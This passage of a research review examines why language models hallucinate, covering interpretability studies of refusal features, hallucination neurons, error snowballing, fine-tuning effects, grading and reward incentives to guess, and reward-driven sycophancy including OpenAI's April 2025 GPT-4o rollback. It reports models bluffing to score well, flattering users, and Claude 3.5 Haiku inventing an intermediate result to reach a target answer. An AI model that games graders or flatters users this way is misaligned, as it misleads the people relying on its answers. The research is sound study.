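2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but for Batkin the "can't answer" features outweigh them.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

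A model can invent an answer when the last step happens but it lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. The researchers then strengthened or weakened features to see whether the replies changed.

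| Question | Change to the internal state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features weakened | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Not enough to cause a refusal |
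| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" features strengthened | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" features weakened | Eventually refuses |

Four of the five results fit the proposed mechanism. The third row doesn't, because a feature that promotes refusal should have been able to cause a refusal. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They tested a handful of questions and chose to present cases where their method had worked. Their account of the Karpathy error is well supported, but they don't estimate how many of the model's hallucinations arise the same way.

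The Karpathy error is close to what Cheang and colleagues call an associated hallucination. In both studies, models treat familiarity with a subject as knowledge of the particular fact. An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports a similar error in Gemma 2 2B, which confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when it answers in Arabic. Manipulating the model's entity features affects this wrong answer too.

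A model can say "I don't know" because of the role it is playing, even when it is able to answer. A research note on Anthropic's website Transformer Circuits Thread reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27 to 3√3 in its usual role. When told that it was a preschool student, it said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks.

### When the signal doesn't reach the answer

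The name's familiarity explains the Karpathy error, but some models also invent answers about names they have clearly registered as unfamiliar. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards, a probe could perfectly distinguish the invented things from the real ones. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

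The network seems to respond to more than odd spelling. The probe might have been picking up on spelling, since made-up names often look odd, but another internal signal separated common real names from obscure ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993.

The researchers then asked whether the pattern that reveals an invented name is the same one that leads to a refusal. Each pattern is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states, so the angle between them measures how similar they are. The angle was about 83°, where 0° would mean the patterns were the same and 90° would mean they were unrelated. One direction detected invented names perfectly, but pushing the internal state along it made the model refuse less often. Removing the detection signal left the model's next-token predictions essentially unchanged.

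Mixing the two directions worked better. The researchers rotated the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction and added the result to the internal state. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. The test used only 30 questions of each invented kind, but it shows that Gemma could refuse many more of them with little harm to its correct answers.

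The angle between the detection and refusal directions doesn't explain the failure. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle, about 78°, and refused every question about an invented thing. In Gemma, two directions that each detected invented names almost perfectly were about 83° apart, so there is no single detection direction to compare with refusal. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle can't predict whether a model is easy to steer. Their clearest evidence is that a signal a simple probe could read without error went mostly unused in the model's answers.

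Kazei found another pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, which refused only questions about events after its training data ended. Of 784 questions, the model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On obscure questions about earlier events, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger.

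Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs show that it refuses by default and that a familiar name suppresses the refusal. Qwen3-1.7B appears to work the other way, answering by default, and a recent date seems to trigger the refusal. A search through 32,768 features of Qwen3-1.7B found several connected with refusing but none that marked an invented answer. The features came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in its internal state, so the search could have missed a marker. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, refusing 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei infers that post-training determines which default a model has.

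In the same study, a single push towards refusal often failed to prevent an answer. Kazei shifted Qwen3-1.7B's internal state towards refusal just before it replied to 30 questions that it had previously answered wrongly. With a large enough push, all 30 replies opened with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state had about the same effect. Gemma 2 2B turned more of these openings into full refusals, with 87% under an extreme push and 30–40% under moderate ones.

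Pushing the other way, toward answering, was more effective. Of 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had refused, 77% now received a wrong answer. The model had therefore lacked most of the knowledge needed to answer them, and refusing was correct.

These results support the second half of the premise, that a sign of ignorance often fails to change the reply, but they don't support a single explanation for the failure. A familiar name can suppress the refusal, a clear signal can fail to affect the output, or the model may have learned to refuse only in response to a cue such as a date. Llama's refusals show that the failure isn't inevitable, even in small models.

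### The search for hallucination neurons

A more ambitious claim is that a few specific neurons, the individual units of the network, underlie hallucination. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for them in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. They then measured how much each neuron contributed as the model wrote the words of the answer.

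A classifier learned to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, under a penalty that made it keep only the most useful neurons, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000. On new trivia questions, classifiers using these "H-neurons" were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They usually worked on invented subjects too, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was 43%, worse than guessing.

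Gao and colleagues propose that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and tested four behaviours. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading information, agree with a user's mistaken objection and carry out harmful instructions. The effect was uneven, and in Gemma-3-4B agreement with mistaken objections first rose and then fell. Tripling a neuron's activity can also push a network into states it never normally reaches, so some of the changes may reflect general disruption.

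The signal from the H-neurons exists before post-training. The team found that classifiers trained on the finished assistants also detected wrong answers in the corresponding base models, with AUROCs above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. In most models, post-training also changed the H-neurons less than other neurons. These results don't show that pretraining created a tendency to comply, because a neuron that responds whenever recall fails would predict errors in both versions of a model, whether or not it caused them.

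The first replications support the detection result more than the causal one. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, applied an adapted version of the method to Gemma 3 4B. Nine of its 348,160 neurons were enough to predict wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81. Silencing these nine lowered accuracy on the questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The test counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have refused more often or simply performed worse. Either way, silencing the neurons did not make its answers more accurate.

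The method seems to pick a few neurons from a much larger group that carries the same information. Across three sets of questions, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely matched that of neurons the classifier had left out, and no neuron appeared in all three selections.

Researchers disagree about how general that information is. The trivia classifier of Cavus and colleagues did well on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.87. But in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models across six fields and found that the average score fell from 0.78 within a field to 0.56 in a different one. The choice of fields may explain the difference. Trivia and biomedical questions both ask for facts, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi included moral reasoning and vulnerabilities in computer code, where a wrong answer need not come from a missing fact. If so, H-neurons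 detect failed recall, much as the probes of Cheang and colleagues do, and there may be no general hallucination mechanism.

### How an early mistake commits the rest of the answer

The studies so far mostly concern the moment before an answer or a short answer itself. In a longer reply, each token becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. If a model is asked whether 97 is prime and begins with "No", a fluent continuation would name a number between 1 and 97 that divides it. No such number exists, so the wrong first token leads to a second false statement.

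In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions that often led ChatGPT and GPT-4 to give a wrong answer and then justify it with a false claim. When the researchers asked about the claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore reject most of the false claims they had made to support their earlier answers, so these errors are hard to blame on missing knowledge.

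*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through associations between pieces of text. A false statement already in the text makes further false statements more likely, just as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. But earlier text doesn't always determine what follows, since most of the refusal openings that Kazei forced on Qwen3-1.7B didn't lead to a refusal.

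Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to lack support if the claim before it did. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Much of this rise comes from larger models' improvement after a supported claim, where the chance that the next claim would be unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. After an unsupported claim, the ratios imply a smaller fall, from about 80% to 50%.

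The paper's title and its claim that bigger models are less reliable need qualification. In its main test, the share of unsupported claims in the smallest Qwen3 model's answers rose from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model deteriorated more, but even the end of its answers was much more accurate than the start of the smaller model's.

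Snowballing may not cause all of the deterioration. Writers tend to put the best-known facts about a subject first, and a model that does the same will reach harder facts later. Chakrabarti tried to control for difficult topics by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty can also vary within an answer.

More direct evidence comes from comparing each model, token by token, with a larger one. At the first unsupported claim, the smaller model's uncertainty about the next token and its disagreement with the larger model both jumped. The uncertainty halved within one token, but the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. The smaller model's confidence about how to continue therefore recovered while the mistake was still affecting what it wrote.

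Chakrabarti then used the larger model to make the smaller one avoid tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. Intervening only between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21–60% of the second claims. This supports the idea that early errors cause later ones. But the larger model supplied information that the smaller one may not have had, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller model could have stopped by itself.

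A model that reasons before answering can avoid some mistakes, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the Ds in DEEPSEEK. But the reasoning is also text that the model has to continue, and it can start from a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in one calculation, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku predates Anthropic's models with extended reasoning, so this case doesn't show how often those models do the same.

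## How fine-tuning and grading teach a model to guess

Suppose a developer pays someone to write example answers to 100 factual questions. The writer knows or can look up 95 of the answers and writes "I don't know" for the other five. The language model trained on these examples had learned only 60 of the answers beforehand. If it imitates the writer perfectly, it will output "I don't know" for five questions and answer the other 95, including at least 35 whose answers it had not learned.

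The forum essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which dates from the time of GPT-3, gives the general argument. ("Behavior cloning" means training by imitation.) When the writer knows something that the model doesn't, the closest imitation available to the model is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) × P(h)

Here x is the answer, h is the fact the writer knew, and the sum covers every possible value of h. Drawing an answer from P(x) amounts to guessing h and then writing what a person who knew h would write. Someone who knows a birthday states it plainly, so the model states its guess plainly too.

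A gap in skill has the same effect as a gap in knowledge. If the writer is good at mental arithmetic and rarely needs a calculator, a model with weaker arithmetic learns to use one just as rarely. Conversely, a model that knows more than the writer can learn to ask for information it doesn't need.

### When new facts damage old ones

The essay offers no measurements. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment on what happens when the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. They asked a model each question many times, preceded by different sample questions, and ranked the facts from those it always got right to those it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

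The model learned the unknown facts more slowly. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, and these errors rose in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage.

One explanation is that the model had learned to assert things it didn't know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this against other explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in two Qwen models and a Llama model. When they trained the smaller Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts reached 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

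Next they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made by combining real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally new to the model, so a habit of asserting unknown things should have developed equally with either. But learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while learning the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

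The damage was greater when the invented places more closely resembled real cities. The table gives results for 10,000 invented places of each kind. Similarity measures how close the model's internal states for the invented places were to those for real cities before fine-tuning, with a maximum of 1.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
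| Name-like, with two tokens replaced by random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the network as a store of links between places and countries. Training the model to link Bergadena with Greece also changes how strongly it links Milan with Greece:

change for Milan ∝ learning rate × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

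The model's internal states for the two names overlap. If enough such changes together overcome Milan's existing link with Italy, the model outputs that Milan is in Greece. A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so learning it does little harm. Self-distillation reduces the harm by penalising the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2 while still letting the model learn the new facts.

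These experiments explain forgetting better than they explain guessing. The accuracy test used only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing would show up on questions that the model could never answer, and the experiments didn't measure whether fine-tuning made the model less willing to abstain on those. The imitation argument remains plausible, but it needs different evidence.

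In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the harm from fine-tuning on new facts depends on the kind of fact as well as the number. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught a Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on a set of questions in which every question about one attribute, such as the university, concerned people it had not been taught about. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had been taught about. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real questions from Wikidata. A few new facts did much more harm when the fine-tuning set contained no previously taught facts of the same kind.

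The damaged models attended less to the person's name when they answered. Ferrando and colleagues had seen the same change in Gemma when they strengthened its unknown-name feature. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training restored the damaged models' attention to the name and much of their accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning data seem to harm accuracy less than these artificial sets. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, its accuracy on a set of known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its level before training. New facts in the example answers therefore do cause errors, but probably only a modest share of them, and developers can avoid most of the harm.

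### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Grading creates a more general pressure to guess. Let p be the chance that a model's best guess is right. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. The average score for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Guessing beats abstaining when its expected score is greater than 0, which means p > L/(1 + L). The table shows what happens if the model has a 30% chance of being right.

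| Error penalty (L) | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score for a guess with a 30% chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | Abstain |

Binary grading is the case L = 0, where any chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer. If a question has a right answer among a finite number of possibilities, at least one of them must have some chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that knows as much but admits when it is unsure.

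Partial credit for abstaining works as well as a penalty for errors. Deducting L points for a wrong answer leads to the same choices as giving no points for a wrong answer and L/(1 + L) points for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 points is equivalent to a credit of 0.75.

The proof covers whether a model should answer, but not how it should word the answer. A grader that checks only the date might accept "possibly 12 March" as readily as "12 March". Binary grading would then reward guessing without rewarding false confidence, and a hedged guess is not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out such hedges.

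### The same incentive in reinforcement learning

A reward in reinforcement learning changes the model, while a test score alone does not. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Suppose that out of eight responses, one is right, six are wrong and one is an abstention. Under binary grading, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. With an error penalty of 1, it is −0.625.

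| Answer | Binary reward | Difference from average | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one answer) | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.625 |
| Wrong (six answers) | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.375 |
| Abstention (one answer) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.625 |

Under binary grading, training discourages the abstention exactly as strongly as each wrong answer. Some versions of the method also divide the reward differences by the spread of the rewards, which changes the strength of both effects but keeps them equal. If wrong answers are penalized, training makes the same abstention more likely.

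If none of the eight answers is right, they all get a reward of 0, which is also their average, so the model learns nothing from that question. This usually happens when the model guesses a birthday at random, since eight independent guesses include the right date only about 2% of the time. If each guess has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of the eight is right 94% of the time. The pressure to guess therefore comes mainly from questions the model sometimes gets right. This pressure leads to invented birthdays only if the model carries the habit of guessing over to questions where it has almost no chance.

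Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that models do carry the habit over to questions they can't answer. The researchers trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The training algorithm did not compare answers within a group, but the rewards were the same as in the binary example.

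The researchers then tested the models on problems with no answer, such as a word problem missing a necessary number. Refusals fell in all four models. On one set of 600 such problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 30% to 8%, and after training the other three models refused 1% or fewer. Refusals also fell on unanswerable questions about the world, such as where all aliens are located.

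In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the 600 problems, while its accuracy on five tests of answerable mathematics fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model guess.

This is direct evidence that binary rewards can change behaviour in the way the third premise of the common account predicts. However, Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so they missed doubt expressed in other words. A problem with missing information is also different from a question whose answer the model never learned. And because they didn't train a model on the original problems with a penalty for errors, the experiment can't separate the effect of scoring refusals like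 errors from the effect of never showing the model a problem it ought to refuse.

### The case of OpenAI's o3

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports that a commercial model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning invented more answers than its predecessor on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate, as OpenAI reported it |
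|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's weak result to its small size. It said that o3 made more claims, both right and wrong, and that more research was needed to find the cause. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. The share of attempted answers that were wrong would then have risen from about 25% for o1 to 36% for o3.

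These numbers illustrate how accuracy and invention can rise together. More guessing would fit them, but o1 and o3 differed in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that binary rewards were responsible. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved its dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had apparently published no further details of the test. On SimpleQA, a public set of factual questions, the rise in invented answers was smaller, from 44% to 51%.

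### How popular tests grade abstention

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests behind four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (fixing real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for saying "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a model may score lower for abstaining than for inventing an answer, because the grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Language models used as graders can also mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

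Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some less prominent tests reward abstention. In one test of social bias, for example, a model reads about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after a bombing, has to say who probably planted the bomb, and is marked correct if it answers that nobody can tell.

An accuracy score can leave out a lot, as tests of two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues asked o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, first in the ordinary way and then with the rule that abstaining earns nothing, so the model should always guess.

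| Model and conditions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With an error penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would average about −0.05 and o4-mini about −0.56. Kalai and colleagues described an earlier comparison in a 2025 blog post for OpenAI, which gave different percentages but ranked the models the same way.

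When GPT-5-mini declined to answer, its guess would usually have been wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. The model could guess as freely as o4-mini, but it usually didn't guess unless told to.

### Telling the model how its answers will count

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". They tested how such a rubric would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

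A February 2026 test of this on SimpleQA used four models and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell below shows the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
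| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, by 7 points for GPT-5. The scores with a penalty of 1 imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy does not reflect that improvement. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the check.

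Stating the rule reverses the incentive because the model can then abstain or guess as the rule requires. When errors are penalized, abstaining on conflicting answers saves more points than it loses. When they are not, the rule is never to abstain, so the researchers changed the last step of the check to have the model compare its two answers and give the better one. This change improved accuracy slightly. The safeguard in the third column is therefore a different procedure from the one in the first, and the reversal there depends on both that change and the stated rule.

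The check also scores better under a hidden penalty, as the second column shows. But a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautious to be, and a developer can object that the chosen penalty is arbitrary. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised all four scores even without the check; Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more when the stated penalty was higher.

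The four models didn't abstain enough. With error penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. Telling a model the penalty for an error helps only to the extent that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, where people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers. A wrong guess about an acronym also does less harm than one about the capacity of a lift. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with no stated rule are closer to real conversations. A good score under an open rubric shows that a model can control its guessing when the prompt states the stakes, but not that it will judge them well by itself.

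### Whether the incentive caused the guessing

Unlike a training reward, a leaderboard score on GPQA doesn't change a model's weights, so a proof that guessing raises the score doesn't establish why the model guesses. Kalai and colleagues concede in their blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Other accounts of the argument do not clearly separate evaluation from post-training. In a talk in December 2025, Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, said that current evaluations are binary and concluded from this that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as errors. *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, likewise gives good benchmark results as an example of what post-training aims for.

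Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. Suppose a company trains two versions of a model, and the one that abstains more is slightly less accurate. If the company keeps the other version, and makes similar choices many times, its models will come to guess more, even if the training reward never penalised abstaining.

This could well happen, but Kalai and colleagues offer no records of developers making such choices. Their SimpleQA experiment measures how much accuracy a developer would lose by adopting a safeguard, not how many developers rejected one for that reason. The incentive also isn't decisive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini, an older model.

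The objection has less force for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because the reward itself can be binary. Shi and colleagues used such a reward, and their models largely stopped refusing. But they designed the reward themselves and tested small models. In its account of o3's training, OpenAI mentions large-scale reinforcement learning but does not specify how it scored abstentions. The incentive to guess is therefore well established for commercial models, but it is unclear how much it contributes to their invented answers.

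Checkable answers also account for only part of post-training. In ordinary conversation, the reward usually comes from a model of human preferences, so whether it encourages the model to abstain depends on how people react when an assistant admits it doesn't know.

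## How human preference rewards reassurance over correction

A person might be asked to compare two answers about the molecular target of an obscure drug, one that confidently names a target and one that expresses uncertainty. If they can't check the facts, they may well prefer the first, and the developer then records a win for it even if the target is wrong. Rewards based on people's preferences can therefore favor a wrong guess, whereas binary grading gives a guess a point only if it matches the answer key.

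According to the fourth premise of the common account, this happens often enough to teach models to reassure people instead of correcting them.

### From preferences to rewards

Developers usually fit the reward model to people's choices with a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If two answers have rewards r_A and r_B, then

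P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If raters who can't check the facts prefer the confident answer 70% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − λ × drift

Drift is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's answers, and λ is the penalty weight. The best possible model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two possible answers, this means

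new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/λ)

A gap of 0.85 and a penalty weight of 0.5 multiply the odds of the confident answer by about 5.4, so a model that gave that answer half the time now gives it about 84% of the time. The table shows the result for other starting rates and penalty weights.

| Confident answers before training | After training, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
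| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 11% | 22% | 78% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 41% |

With a weight of 1, the model that starts at even odds ends up matching the raters. With a smaller weight, it becomes more one-sided than they are. The calculation does not depend on whether the confident answer is right. Real training only approximates this ideal solution, but the calculation shows how a moderate preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

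An agreeable answer can win most comparisons and still have a lower reward than the average correction. Suppose raters prefer it to each of nine weak corrections 60% of the time, but prefer one excellent correction to it 99% of the time. The agreeable answer wins 54% of all comparisons. Yet the weak corrections' rewards are each only 0.41 below its own, while the excellent correction's is 4.6 above, so the average correction earns about 0.1 more. Light training would then make corrections more common. A few strong preferences against falsehoods can therefore outweigh a larger number of mild preferences for reassurance.

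### What people and reward models prefer

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues gave early evidence about real human preferences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). By Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's account, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

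Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how public reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake and answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a suggested answer or as an objection to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. The endorsements received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

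They then had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreement earned higher rewards, and correction more common on the rest. After reinforcement learning, the model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version it started from.

These results support the mechanism, but on 60–70% of the prompts the reward models did not favour the comforting falsehood. In most of those cases, preference training should reduce agreement with the user's mistake. A reward model also only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on, so it may miss distinctions that they would make.

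This experiment tested agreement, but an invented answer can often win approval just by sounding confident. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. People can have a similar bias. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The study measured trust rather than preference between two answers, but a rater who trusts a false answer because it sounds friendly is unlikely to mark it down.

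Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why people might reward agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and so mistake the false answer for the true one. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. They haven't tested this conjecture. Users of chat applications rate answers to their own questions whenever they click a thumbs-up button.

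### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

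This is unusually direct evidence for the premise, because OpenAI knew which rewards it had used. But it changed several things at once and gave only a preliminary assessment of the cause. The complaints were also mainly about flattery and bad advice, so they don't show that the update made GPT-4o invent more facts.

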